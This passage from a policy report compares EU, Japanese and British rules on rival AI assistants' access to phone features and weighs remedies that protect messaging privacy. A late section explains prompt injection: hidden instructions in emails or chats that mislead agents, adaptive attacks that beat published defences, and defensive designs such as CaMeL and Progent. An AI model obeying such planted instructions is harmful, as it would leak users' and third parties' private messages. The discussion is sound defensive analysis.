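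Compliance would depend largely on whether Siri went through the same checks. Apple hasn't said, but its rejection of equal vetting suggests it wants to treat its own software differently. It could split Siri into a conversational model and the system agent, and make its own model send requests just as ChatGPT's does. Rivals would then have the same access as Siri, and Apple would notice at once if a check was too slow or too strict. If Siri could read the phone's data directly while ChatGPT had to send requests, the arrangement would hardly meet a duty to share "the same" features.

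The effect on privacy would vary with the task, and the intermediary suits actions much better than questions. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT to let Anna know that he will be ten minutes late. Apple's agent can find Anna's number and send the message without showing ChatGPT anything. But if he asks what Anna thinks of his holiday plans, an AI model has to read her messages. If Apple's agent passes the text to OpenAI, the privacy benefit is lost. If it writes the answer itself, ChatGPT becomes little more than a front end for Apple's AI. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) also describes the proposal as limiting the data that assistants could reach.

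Apple's software would have access to the requests people make to its competitors. These requests would show which new uses were becoming popular, so Apple would have to keep them from its product teams, as it must already do with developers' confidential information.

A rival would also struggle to match Siri's speed and reliability unless both used the same channel. If a task takes ten steps of half a second each, a check that adds half a second to each step doubles the time from five seconds to ten. If Apple's agent misunderstands 2% of requests, a rival that plans all ten steps perfectly will still complete the task only about 82% of the time. The range of features a rival can offer could be an even greater limit. A developer that wanted to warn users about a scam while they were reading it would need continuous access to the screen and would have to wait until Apple chose to support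 that.

Apple calls the intermediary "AI-native", so hidden instructions could mislead it too. An attacker whose email fooled Apple's agent could misuse the access of every assistant that relied on it. One well-defended agent may still be safer than many weaker ones, but Apple would have to show this with tests. The agent would also still read Signal unless Apple counted Signal's window as one of the sensitive screens.

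### What the withdrawal costs

iPhone owners in the EU bear the most obvious cost, since they pay for phones that can do less than the same phones elsewhere. The people who would gain most from an assistant that acts for them, such as those who have trouble seeing or typing, probably lose most.

Apple also does not let app developers in the EU test Siri AI features on iOS 27, even though their apps sell worldwide. On Apple's developer forum, Noel133708 asked in *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI* whether Apple offered a remote device or a controlled testing mode. An Apple engineer replied with a link to the form for requesting interoperability. A developer in Lyon may therefore have to release a feature to American customers without testing it, while a competitor in Texas can try it first. This problem looks avoidable, because a test mode for registered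 developers would hardly give Siri AI an advantage with the European public.

Withholding Siri AI gives rival assistants no new capabilities, because without it they have much less access to claim. ChatGPT remains an ordinary app on European iPhones, though it does not have to compete with a more capable Siri.

The argument for accepting these costs is that delay prevents entrenchment. Besides warning about tipping, Scott Morton points out that people generally carry only one phone, so a rival has no other way to reach them on the move. With eighteen months alone in the privileged position, Siri AI might have become the settled choice of millions of Europeans, and the evidence on search defaults suggests that many would not have reconsidered when rivals caught up. This is a strong reason to refuse a long head start. But the delay protects competition only if Apple eventually launches Siri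 AI and gives rivals real access. The delay also does little to stop Siri AI from improving, because Apple can develop it with users elsewhere, and it does nothing about Gemini's lead on Android.

Apple's decision is better for Signal than the outcome either Apple or the Commission wants, because neither Siri AI nor a rival with equivalent access can read chats from the screen of a European iPhone. Neither side intended this as a privacy measure, and it will end when they reach an agreement.

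The Commission cannot fine Apple for withholding a product. Apple risks losing sales by doing so, but it can also put pressure on the regulator. *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026) relays Bloomberg's view that Apple was counting on frustrated customers to turn public opinion against the Commission, and adds that this had not yet happened. The motive is plausible but hard to prove, and Apple may also be sincerely worried about security. Siri AI was also late for reasons unrelated to the European market, and Apple agreed in May to pay $250 million to settle an American lawsuit over that delay (MacRumors, 2026). The delay gives the Commission some reason to doubt an 18-month timetable.

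### The dispute at the end of 2026

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). iOS 27 still came out on 14 September without Siri AI in the EU. The assistant already answered in French on European Macs, so language was not the obstacle. Apple added more languages in iOS 27.2 on 26 October, but Siri AI remained unavailable on European iPhones. By early December there was no sign of an agreement.

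In early October, Bloomberg expected Siri AI to reach European iPhones no earlier than 2027, and possibly much later. Aymeric considers spring 2027 the best case, because Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones about five months after its American launch.

Even that may be optimistic if Apple insists on its intermediary. In June the company reportedly told the French site Numerama that none of its engineers were working on opening Siri AI to competitors. Even if they had started that month, an 18-month project would have run until December 2027. A spring launch would therefore probably need a simpler arrangement, such as the one in the Android order. That order lets Google certify assistants before they read app data or operate other apps, and Apple could ask to do the same. It would then have to let certified rivals use those functions directly, which it has so far refused to do.

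## How Britain and Japan treat assistants on phones, 2025 and 2026

Apple released Siri AI in Japan in autumn 2026, although Japan, like the EU, requires Apple to share operating-system functions with competitors. Japan's law gives Apple more room than the EU's to refuse on security and privacy grounds. Britain has also brought Apple's and Google's phone software under a special regime, but has not yet ordered either company to open its software to other assistants.

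### Japan's smartphone act

Japan's parliament passed the Mobile Software Competition Act in June 2024, and it took full effect in December 2025, according to RIETI's *Competition Policy for Smartphones*. The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) enforces the act, which covers designated providers of mobile operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines, in practice Apple and Google. Wolters Kluwer's *Japan’s Mobile Software Competition Act Grows its Guidelines* calls it the first law of its kind in Asia and adds that similar plans in India and South Korea have partly collapsed under American trade pressure.

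Article 7 contains the two main rules for operating systems. Apple and Google may not block other companies' app stores, though they don't have to let people download apps directly from websites. If Apple and Google use operating-system functions for their own apps, they also may not prevent other businesses from using those functions "with equivalent performance". *Japan*, by Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for open browsers, quotes this explanation from the official guidelines and says that the act allows alternative interfaces.

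The EU's DMA entitles rivals to "the same" features, whereas the Japanese rule is based on how well the rival's product can perform. If Siri needs half a second to read the screen, an interface that takes five seconds would fail the Japanese test. A different interface that is just as fast might pass, so Apple's proposed intermediary for rival assistants could fit Japanese law more easily than European law.

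The duty may also have a gap. It applies when the company uses a function to provide "individual software", the act's term for apps as distinct from the operating system. Gemini reaches Android users through an app, but Apple could argue that Siri is part of iOS, so the duty does not cover what Siri alone can do.

### The listed reasons for refusing access

The act lets a company restrict access for reasons that include security, privacy and the protection of young people. Slaughter and May's *Japan starts public consultation on draft rules for smartphone software competition* explains that the restriction must be necessary, and that the defence fails if a measure that restricts competition less would achieve the same aim. The draft rules added two objectives to the list and said that a company may generally apply criteria such as cybersecurity when it reviews individual apps, unless it discriminates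 without reasonable grounds. The authorities adopted the final guidelines on 29 July 2025.

The European Commission took nearly the opposite position in its 2025 decision on Apple's connected devices. It held that the DMA's exception covers only integrity and that Apple may not examine companies one by one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japanese regulator balances cybersecurity competition concerns in MSCA implementation guidelines* praises the JFTC for a novel approach that strikes a "crucial balance".

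Suppose Apple refuses to let ChatGPT read the screen because private chats could end up on OpenAI's servers. In Europe, Apple would first have to show that such a leak threatens the integrity of iOS. In Japan, it could rely on privacy directly, and the dispute would be about whether a milder measure would work, such as certifying assistants, letting users exclude their messaging apps, or requiring that screen text stay on the phone. Apple already offers an exclusion setting for Siri AI, which would make it harder to argue that only a total ban protects people.

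### What Apple and Google changed in Japan

Apple (2025) announced its changes on 17 December, with the release of iOS 26.2. They allow other app stores and payment methods, add menus for choosing browsers and search engines, and create a process for requesting interoperability with iPhone features. Users in Japan can also assign the iPhone's side button, which normally summons Siri, to another company's voice assistant.

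Apple's *Launching your voice-based conversational app from the side button of iPhone* describes how this works:

1. The developer adds a special permission to the app and writes an action that opens its voice mode.
2. The user assigns the side button to that action.
3. When the user holds the button, the iPhone opens the app on the screen, and the app starts listening.

Tsai, in *iOS 26.2*, suspects that recording begins only once the app has opened, so users may have to wait after pressing the button before they can speak, unlike with Siri. They also end up in the assistant's app.

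The button helps a rival with only the first of an assistant's four tasks, being summoned, so the gain for competition is small. It does not let ChatGPT read the screen or act in other apps, so it does not weaken Signal's promise to its users and barely reduces privacy.

Apple offers the feature only to people who are in Japan and have their Apple account set to that country. heise online's *iPhone Regulation* notes that EU users will not get the button because no rule there requires it. The Commission could probably demand it under Article 6(7), but none of the nine iPhone features it ordered Apple to open in 2025 concerns summoning an assistant.

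Developers also cannot get deeper access by moving to another app store, because every iOS app in Japan must pass a baseline review by Apple, whichever store distributes it. Under Apple's *Changes to iOS in Japan*, an app may not "read outside of the container", meaning its own sandbox. This stops rival agents from reading data in messaging apps, but the rule applies to apps that other companies submit, not to Siri.

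Apple's safeguards for children, which it says it worked on with Japanese regulators, illustrate how narrow a justified restriction can be. Apps from its store may not send users under 13 to a website to pay, and may send users aged 13 to 17 only if a parent approves. Adults face neither limit. A privacy restriction could be similarly narrow, covering banking and messaging apps but leaving the rest of the phone open to assistants.

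Google changed less, because Android was already more open. Engadget's *Apple opens up iOS in Japan in response to new regulations* lists menus for choosing browsers and search engines, and more ways to pay, but no changes for assistants.

In August 2026, eight app industry bodies, including the Mobile Content Forum, complained that the act was failing to achieve its aims, according to ケータイ Watch's *「スマホ新法」施行半年も代替アプリストア・決済浸透せず、MCFなどが法の適正な執行を訴え* (2026). Few people were using the alternative stores and payment methods. These bodies represent businesses that want lower fees, and their complaint concerns stores more than assistants. Still, it suggests that formal permission to compete has so far changed little in Japan.

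### Siri AI's Japanese launch

Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported that Siri AI came out in English on 14 September 2026, with Japanese among the languages planned for October. Apple released the additional languages on 26 October. According to 9to5Mac, some features have usage limits because they depend on large models in data centres, and most paid iCloud+ plans raise those limits. These are ordinary commercial terms. There is no sign that Apple had to make concessions to rival assistants to launch in Japan, or that it asked the JFTC for a temporary exemption like the one it reportedly sought from the Commission.

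### Britain's designation of mobile platforms

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity if the company's market power there is large and firmly established and its position is strategically important (CMA, 2025). The CMA designated Apple and Google on 22 October 2025 for five years.

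The CMA defined each company's "mobile platform" as a single activity covering its phone and tablet operating systems, app distribution, and browser and browser engine. *SMS decision notice Apple* describes their common purpose as helping users and providers of digital content interact on mobile devices. The definition does not list AI assistants separately, which leaves a gap similar to the one in the DMA.

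The CMA considered whether AI might soon weaken Apple and Google and found this unlikely within the next five years, according to PocketGamer.biz's *CMA designates Apple and Google with strategic market status on mobile*. The finding supports regulating phones now, because it means the CMA does not expect assistants to make the operating system unimportant before the designations expire. A developer could also cite it to argue that a rival agent will still depend on Apple and Google for years.

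Designation does not itself require a company to share features. The CMA has to consult on and then write a separate conduct requirement for each problem it wants to fix. This lets it tailor each rule to one company, but developers have no general right to equal access in the meantime.

### Commitments before orders

The CMA has so far accepted voluntary commitments on interoperability instead of imposing requirements. Since 1 April 2026, Apple has been committed to letting developers request access to features of iOS and iPadOS. According to Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action*, it must consider these requests fairly and objectively. Google's commitments cover app review, app ranking and the use of developers' data, but include nothing comparable on interoperability.

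The CMA says it will move to formal requirements if the commitments prove ineffective. Until then, developers in Britain who ask for screen access can expect fair consideration but may not get it. Developers in Europe still complained of delays and refusals under a binding process, so there is little reason to expect a voluntary one to work better.

The CMA has also put other work ahead of assistants. In October 2026 it proposed to make Apple let other companies' wallets use the iPhone's near-field communication chip, which handles contactless payments. Apple would have to offer access on "fair, reasonable, transparent and non-discriminatory terms". Those terms might allow it to charge for access, which the DMA's interoperability duty forbids. The CMA expects to turn next to browser engines and connected devices. It is monitoring the adoption of AI and says it may act in areas outside its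 plans if concerns emerge.

Britain has gone further on AI assistants under a separate designation, which covers Google's search service. On 23 September 2026 the CMA (2026) proposed that Google should ask people to choose a search service when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome, and again every year. ChatGPT and similar assistants could appear among the choices if they met criteria including technical and security requirements. The CMA expected to decide by the end of the year.

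The yearly prompt is a sensible response to evidence that many people keep a default through inattention. But someone who picks ChatGPT would get a different search service, not an agent that can read messages or operate apps, so the security conditions can be much less strict than those for screen automation.

Another measure from the same search case is closer to what Signal wants. In June 2026 the CMA required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in its search results. This gave outside companies a right to refuse the designated company's own AI, which goes further than a right to the same access. The rule does not apply to phones, and a newspaper's public articles are very different from private messages. But it shows that a competition authority can impose such a right without waiting for a rival AI company to complain.

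### Britain's exemption for benefits to users

A company accused of breaching a British conduct requirement can rely on the countervailing benefits exemption in section 29 of the 2024 Act. The exemption does not list security or privacy, but both can count as benefits. The company has to persuade the CMA of five things:

1. Its conduct benefits users or potential users of the service.
2. The benefits outweigh the harm to competition.
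3. Users could not get the benefits without the conduct.
4. The conduct is proportionate to those benefits.
5. The conduct does not eliminate or prevent effective competition.

The Japanese defence appears to depend on whether the restriction is necessary for a listed aim. Britain accepts more kinds of benefit, but it also requires the company to show that the benefit outweighs the loss of competition. If blocking rivals' access to the screen were the only way to prevent leaks, Apple might succeed in Japan however much its rivals suffered. In Britain it would still fail if the restriction left no effective competition between agents.

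The CMA would find it difficult to weigh privacy against users' choice of assistant. Suppose a ban on screen access prevents 50,000 people each year from having a conversation leaked, but stops five million from using an assistant they would prefer. These effects have no common unit, so the outcome would depend heavily on the CMA's judgement.

### The three laws side by side

| | EU: Digital Markets Act | Japan: smartphone act | Britain: 2024 Act |
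|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Seven gatekeepers at the end of 2025; the operating systems are iOS, iPadOS, Android and Windows | Apple and Google, for smartphone software | Apple and Google, for their mobile platforms |
| **Duty on system features** | Free access to the same features as the gatekeeper's own services | Use of functions with equivalent performance | None until the CMA imposes a requirement; Apple has promised to consider requests |
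| **Permitted defences** | Strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect integrity | Necessary measures for security, privacy, young people and other listed aims, if nothing less restrictive works | Benefits to users that outweigh the harm and meet the other conditions |
| **Who must prove the defence** | The gatekeeper | Probably the company, since the defence is an exception to a ban | The company must persuade the CMA |
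| **What assistants had gained by early December 2026** | An order to open Android, mostly by August 2027 | The iPhone's side button | A fair hearing for requests on iOS, and a proposed place on Google's search menu |

Neither Japan nor Britain covers Windows under these rules, so they don't apply to an agent such as Copilot on a PC. The European order would give assistants far more than the other two regimes do, but almost none of it had reached users by the end of 2026, while the Japanese button already works.

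### Whether the wider defence made the difference

Apple prefers the Japanese law to the DMA and has called it better at protecting children, according to 9to5Mac. Supporters of the law could also argue that a wider security defence leads to more products and less conflict, since Japanese iPhone owners have both Siri AI and a button for rival assistants, while Europeans have neither.

The evidence does not establish that the wording of Japan's defence led Apple to launch Siri AI there. Japan and the EU differ in what their regulators have asked for as well as in their defences. When Apple announced Siri AI, the Commission had already drafted detailed rules for assistants on Android, and Apple expected similar demands for iOS. The JFTC had published no comparable list of demands. Apple may have launched in Japan because no regulator there was asking it to give other assistants access to the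 screen, in which case the wording of the defence made little difference.

Evidence from Britain and the Mac supports this explanation. Apple said it withheld Siri AI because of the DMA, which does not apply in Britain, and Britain had not imposed a binding duty on Apple to give rivals the same access as its assistant. Apple also offers Siri AI in the EU on Macs, which the interoperability duty does not cover. In both cases, Apple could launch without preparing the same access for competitors.

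Japan's experience shows that a law can allow security and privacy as defences and still obtain a concession from Apple. It provides much less evidence about whether such a law would open the functions that matter most to an agent, because the side button exposes no other app's data, so Apple had little reason to use the defence. The act had been in full effect for only a year, and Siri AI had been available in Japanese for less than six weeks.

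A wider defence also would not by itself protect the promises an app makes to its users. All three laws let the maker of the operating system justify keeping other companies' agents out, but none of these defences requires it to keep its own agent out. Apple could tell the JFTC that it must stop ChatGPT from reading Signal messages to protect privacy, while Siri AI continued to read them whenever a user asked.

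The British test might take the messenger's users into account more easily, since many people who write to an iPhone owner also use iPhones and could count as beneficiaries. A correspondent with an Android phone would be harder to include, although the same message would be exposed. Even then, the exemption would only excuse a restriction that Apple had chosen to impose.

A refusal in Japan would be a better test than anything so far. If the developer of a rival assistant asked for Siri AI's access to the screen and Apple refused on privacy grounds, the JFTC would have to decide whether certification or a setting for each app could protect people without a refusal. It would also have to decide whether Apple had reasonable grounds for treating its own agent differently.

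## Remedies that could keep both competition and app guarantees

At the end of 2026, regulators and lawmakers had six main remedies to choose from. They could make the phone's own agent removable, give rivals equal access to its interfaces, limit every agent to the actions that apps declare, let apps refuse all agents, have an independent body certify agents, or make every agent work through one intermediary in the operating system. Most of these help either rival assistants or the apps whose contents agents read, but not both.

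An example shows the differences. Lena uses Signal on an Android phone and wants an AI agent to summarise the past week's chat with her brother Tom. The chat has 150 messages, and in some of them Tom discusses a medical test. Tom uses no AI agents, and nobody has asked him about Lena using one. Signal's screenshot block is off, so Gemini can read the chat from the screen, but ChatGPT can read it only if Lena copies it across.

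### Removing the phone's own agent

If Lena uninstalls Gemini, it can no longer read her chats. The DMA already requires gatekeepers to make most preinstalled apps easy to uninstall, and an American court could order something similar after finding an illegal tie.

Removing an app may leave parts of the agent behind. According to FSFE's *DMA* (2026), a summary of the charity's submission on the Android case, Android phones silently install AI models that take up several gigabytes and that users cannot delete. FSFE wants users to be able to remove such components completely and recover the storage, with reinstallation only if the user explicitly agrees.

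Even complete removal barely helps rivals, because ChatGPT gains no access when Gemini loses it. Lena still has no summary, and Tom's privacy depends on a choice he can't see. Shipping phones with the agent switched off would protect more people, since many never change a default. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives this some support, because it requires companies to process, by default, only the personal data that each purpose needs.

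### Equal access to interfaces

The Android order takes this approach under Article 6(7) of the DMA. Japan's smartphone act could support a similar obligation, Britain's CMA could include one in a conduct requirement, and an American court could impose one on a company that had broken antitrust law.

This remedy helps rivals the most, but it also does the most damage to Signal's promise. Lena can let ChatGPT read the chat just as Gemini does, and Tom's messages about his test may then reach OpenAI's servers as well as Google's. The European Commission points out that users can choose services with better privacy. Tom would benefit if Lena replaced Gemini with an agent that processes everything on the phone, but he depends on her to make that choice.

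Stronger warnings might make users more careful, but Scott Morton notes that platforms have used burdensome permissions and warnings to defeat earlier remedies. A regulator that wants a warning before an agent reads a private chat should therefore require Google's Gemini to show it too.

ACT, an app developers' trade group that receives funding from Apple, objected that the Commission's draft would help well-funded AI companies compete with Gemini while bringing other developers "uncertainty and risk". The Commission expects those developers to gain more engagement when agents use their apps. That may be true of a food delivery service, but Signal gains much less because it sells no advertising, and it has more to lose because it promises privacy.

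### Only the actions an app declares

Under this remedy, agents could use structured integration but could not read other apps' screens or operate them by tapping. Signal could declare a "send a message" action but no "read a chat" action. Any agent could then reply to Tom on Lena's behalf, but none could summarise what he wrote. Signal could also declare a "summarise this chat" action, run a small AI model inside its own app and show Lena the result there. The agent would start the task without receiving any of Tom's words.

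Gemini and its rivals would compete on equal terms, but all of them would be less useful. If Lena has 60 apps and only 12 declare actions, an agent can work in only those 12. A large app might also declare its actions only to one favoured agent, so the remedy would need a rule that an action open to one certified agent is open to all.

The Android order leaves screen automation in place, and Article 6(7) offers no obvious way to take it away from Google. The CMA has more freedom because its conduct requirements can bar a designated company from using data unfairly, although nobody has tested whether that covers an agent reading another company's app.

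### A right to refuse every agent

An app could instead mark certain screens as private. The operating system would hide them from every agent, including its own, and would withhold the related notifications and stored files. Screen readers for disabled people would need an exemption, with checks to stop ordinary agents from posing as screen readers.

If Signal marked its chats, neither Gemini nor ChatGPT could summarise them. Tom would have the protection he expected, and the two agents would be equally restricted. Lena would lose a feature she wanted, although she could still copy the text by hand. Signal could let her lift the block for one chat and one task. Tom's privacy would then depend on her again, but only if she deliberately lifted the block.

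No competition law in force clearly gives apps this right. EU lawmakers could add it to the DMA. The CMA's rule letting publishers refuse Google's AI search features suggests a British version is possible.

### Amazon v. Perplexity and the misuse of refusal

App developers can also block AI agents to protect their own business. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that the assistant was not allowed in its store, and in November 2025 sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Perplexity had chosen not to send a "user-agent string" identifying the assistant as an AI agent (SCC Online, 2026). Amazon said this label would have let it block the assistant.

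Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing AI product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day (2026). On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data they had obtained. She relied on *Power Ventures*, in which Facebook had won against a company that kept entering users' accounts, with the users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended Chesney's order during the appeal.

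On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the user had accessed Amazon, because the assistant is a tool and not a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the court worried about exposing ordinary users of agents to criminal liability. The court limited its ruling to this statute and these facts, and in a footnote it left Amazon free to restrict its customers through its terms of service.

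On 10 September, the court again sided against Amazon and left the ruling in place. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion, in which the court warned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." On 21 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon was accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon had also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store.

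A switch in Android that let apps refuse AI agents would give Amazon much of what the Ninth Circuit denied it, at least for its phone app, without a lawsuit. Amazon would not need Perplexity to identify its agent, because Android can identify which app is requesting access to the screen. Amazon's motive could be purely commercial, since an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product may ignore every advertisement.

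Law professor Eric Goldman observes that website operators need a legal power to fend off attacks but will claim more of it than they need. The same is probably true of app developers. Lawmakers could let apps hide from AI agents only those screens that show other people's private communications, passwords or payment approvals. Amazon could then hide the page where a customer confirms a payment but not its search results, while Signal could hide almost everything because most of its screens show private messages.

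WhatsApp is a harder case, because its chats deserve the same protection as Signal's but its owner has an assistant of its own. Meta could refuse ChatGPT and Gemini on privacy grounds while encouraging people to use Meta AI inside WhatsApp. To prevent this, the right to refuse could lapse for any type of content that the app's owner gives to its own assistant. Signal has no assistant, so the condition would not affect it. A dominant app that refused a rival would still have to comply with antitrust law.

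### Certification by an independent body

An outside body could test every agent, including Gemini, against public criteria before it gets deep access to the operating system. The Android order only partly meets this standard, since Google drafts the terms and approves the certifiers. The Commission could require more independence from Google in a later specification decision, or lawmakers could build a testing programme on the Cyber Resilience Act.

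Good certification would make leaks less likely, but a certified ChatGPT could still read Lena's chat unless the criteria required agents to leave marked screens alone.

Certifiers should test what agents do rather than rely on what developers declare. Apple cites a 2023 Mozilla study that found discrepancies between privacy labels and privacy policies in about 80% of the popular Google Play apps it examined. However, the cost of testing favours large companies. If one assessment costs €200,000, a company with 100 million users pays a fifth of a cent per user, while a start-up with 100,000 users pays €2.

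Some developers also object to the paperwork. FSFE opposes making access depend on a Google account or a contract with Google, because these contracts can restrict what developers build and how they distribute it. Developers who fear their own governments may not want to reveal their identities. An independent body could reduce both problems by keeping identities from Google and charging fees in proportion to revenue, but it would still need a way to hold dishonest developers accountable.

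Apple objects that outside vetting leaves nobody clearly responsible when a certified agent does harm. The concern is reasonable, but a law can assign liability in advance. The agent's developer could remain liable for the agent, the certifier for careless testing, and the operating-system maker for faults in its interfaces.

### One intermediary for every agent

The last remedy would require every assistant, including Gemini, to go through an intermediary like Apple's proposed Trusted System Agent. This operating system component would read Lena's chat and pass ChatGPT only what the task required.

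A gatekeeper could offer such a design to comply with Article 6(7) or the Japanese act, provided that its own assistant had no faster or broader access. To check this, a regulator would need to compare the component's response times for each assistant.

Tom's messages would reach one program instead of several, and the intermediary could enforce Signal's refusal for all agents at once. If Signal didn't refuse, the intermediary would still read the chat. The summary could also reveal Tom's test result to the assistant's maker, even if the maker never received his exact words.

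| Remedy | Effect on rivals | Can Lena get a summary? | Effect on Tom's privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable agent | Almost none | Not from the agent she removed | Depends on Lena |
| Equal access | Large gain | Yes, from any agent she allows | More companies may receive his messages |
| Declared actions only | Equal but narrower access | Only if Signal offers one | Signal decides what agents receive |
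| Refusal of all agents | Equal exclusion from marked screens | Not unless Signal makes an exception | Strong protection |
| Independent certification | Access for those that pass | Yes | Fewer leaks, but agents still read the chat |
| One intermediary | Equal if the phone's own assistant uses it too | Yes, unless Signal refuses | One program reads the chat, but a summary may leave the phone |

### Separating instructions from data

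All of these remedies work better if engineers can limit the damage when an agent obeys a hidden instruction. Training models to recognise attacks has not been reliable. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of those defences had reportedly stopped almost every attack in their original tests. A certifier that used a fixed set of attacks could also overestimate how well a defence works.

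CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, assumes that an attack will sometimes fool a model and limits what happens next. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose Lena asks an agent to summarise the chat and put any dinner date in her calendar:

1. A planning model sees only Lena's request, not the chat. It writes a short program that fetches the chat, extracts a date, creates the calendar entry and displays a summary.
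2. A second model reads the chat, but it cannot use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each action it checks a rule, such as one that forbids sending text from the chat to anyone Lena has not named.

A hidden order in a chat message to forward everything to a stranger may mislead the second model, but that model has no way to send anything. In AgentDojo, a standard test that simulates email, banking and other tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. It also exchanged nearly three times as much text with the models, which makes it slower and more expensive.

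CaMeL cannot stop every attack. A malicious message could still make the second model write a false summary, for example that Tom had cancelled dinner. The design also does not protect Tom when the agent correctly does what Lena asked.

This design suits declared actions well, because the planner can choose from a known list. Screen automation is harder to protect, since an agent normally looks at each screen before deciding where to tap, and an attacker may have written some of what it sees. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every possible branch before the agent saw any screen. This version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The two tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that regulators who want safe agents should favour declared actions over screen automation.

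### Permissions for one task, and processing on the phone

Permissions can also be much narrower than they are now. Lena's agent could get one-time permission to read one week of one chat, instead of lasting access to the screen. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built *Progent*, a system that checks each of an agent's actions against rules written for its task. On AgentDojo, it cut the share of successful attacks from about 41% to 2%. The result depends on good rules. For example, a rule that lets an agent email anyone would stop very little.

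Narrow permissions should not require a new prompt for every step. In the statement by Kleidermacher and Liderman, Ashwini Rao of the security company Eydle warns that continuous multi-step tasks make consent fatigue far worse. Lena's request could define the permission, and the phone would prompt her again only if the agent tried to go beyond it.

Processing on the phone helps Tom most, because his words do not reach any company's servers. Android could enforce this by blocking network access for whichever model receives the chat, as it already does for the small model that detects wake words. Speed is not a serious obstacle. In 2024 Apple reported that its small model on an iPhone 15 Pro took about 0.6 milliseconds to read each token (a word or part of one) and wrote 30 tokens a second. At those speeds, it would read 150 messages of 20 tokens each in 1.8 seconds and write a 90-token summary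 in 3 seconds.

Local processing uses storage and battery power, and small models make more mistakes than the large ones in data centres. Scott Morton notes that it also needs more capable hardware, which suits Apple's strategy of selling powerful, expensive phones, while makers of cheaper phones can rely on data centres. A rule that kept all of an agent's work on the phone would therefore favour Apple much more than one that covered only private messages.

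### What data protection law gives Tom and Signal

Tom has no claim under competition law, but the GDPR gives him rights. Lena is exempt from the GDPR when she uses an agent for purely personal purposes, but companies that provide the means for this use are not. If Google or OpenAI decides how to store or use the messages, it needs a legal basis for processing Tom's data, and Lena cannot consent for him.

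The company would probably rely on a "legitimate interest", which requires it to weigh its own interests and Lena's against Tom's. Tom could object and ask what data the company holds about him. Using the messages about his medical test is harder to justify, because a legitimate interest alone is not enough for health data. The company would normally need his explicit consent or another exception listed in the GDPR.

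In 2020 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issued guidelines on payment apps that address people in a position similar to Tom's. The Board used the term "silent party" for someone whose data appears in another person's bank records. An app may process that data to serve its customer, but generally may not reuse it for other purposes. By the same reasoning, summarising the chat for Lena might be lawful, while training a model on Tom's messages would not be.

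Enforcement is the weak point, because Tom may never learn that he has something to object to. Companies must in principle inform people whose data they obtain from someone else, but not when this would take disproportionate effort. The ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law on the confidentiality of communications, forbids outsiders to intercept messages without the consent of "the users concerned", which could include Tom. However, it is uncertain whether an agent intercepts a message when it reads it after delivery, at the recipient's request.

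Signal may have a claim too. In October 2024, in a dispute between two German pharmacists, the EU's Court of Justice held that national law may let a company sue a competitor for breaching the GDPR, on the ground that the breach is an unfair commercial practice. Google's messaging app competes with Signal, so in a country that allows such suits, Signal could try to stop Gemini from processing chats unlawfully. It would not have to prove that Google is dominant or that any user switched. The claim would be new, and it would fail if Gemini's processing turned out to be lawful.

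### The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, with stricter checks for operating systems. Makers must limit the ways an attacker could get in, protect the integrity of data and process only the data the product needs for its intended purpose. Apple argues that the Commission's April draft conflicted directly with these duties. Kleidermacher and Liderman quote the testing company DEKRA, which also saw a direct conflict.

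The conflict between competition law and the duty to limit data exposure seems exaggerated. That duty does not forbid every new interface, and certification and narrow permissions are ways to meet both laws. The duty also applies to the operating-system maker's own agent, so a regulator could ask why that agent needs to keep copies of messages that the messaging app has already deleted. The maker has an easy answer, though, because it defines the product's purpose, and almost all data is necessary if that purpose is to remember everything the user has seen.

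Signal could complain to the national authorities that enforce the Act but could not insist on a particular design. The European Commission lists the Act among the laws that protect users when Google opens Android, but most of the Act's duties apply only from 11 December 2027, more than four months after Google must open nearly all the features.

The AI Act adds less. It requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to secure the models themselves, but an agent reading one family's chat is hardly such a risk. Another rule requires companies to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. This could help Tom if Lena's agent answered his messages for her, but not if it only read them, because he wouldn't be interacting with it.

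### Whether identical limits would hold back useful features

If Gemini is limited to the channels open to rivals, Google may have to delay a feature until it has documented and secured the access for everyone. Apple argues that gatekeepers should be free to take different approaches to interoperability and security, because a single approach would remove one of the ways phones compete.

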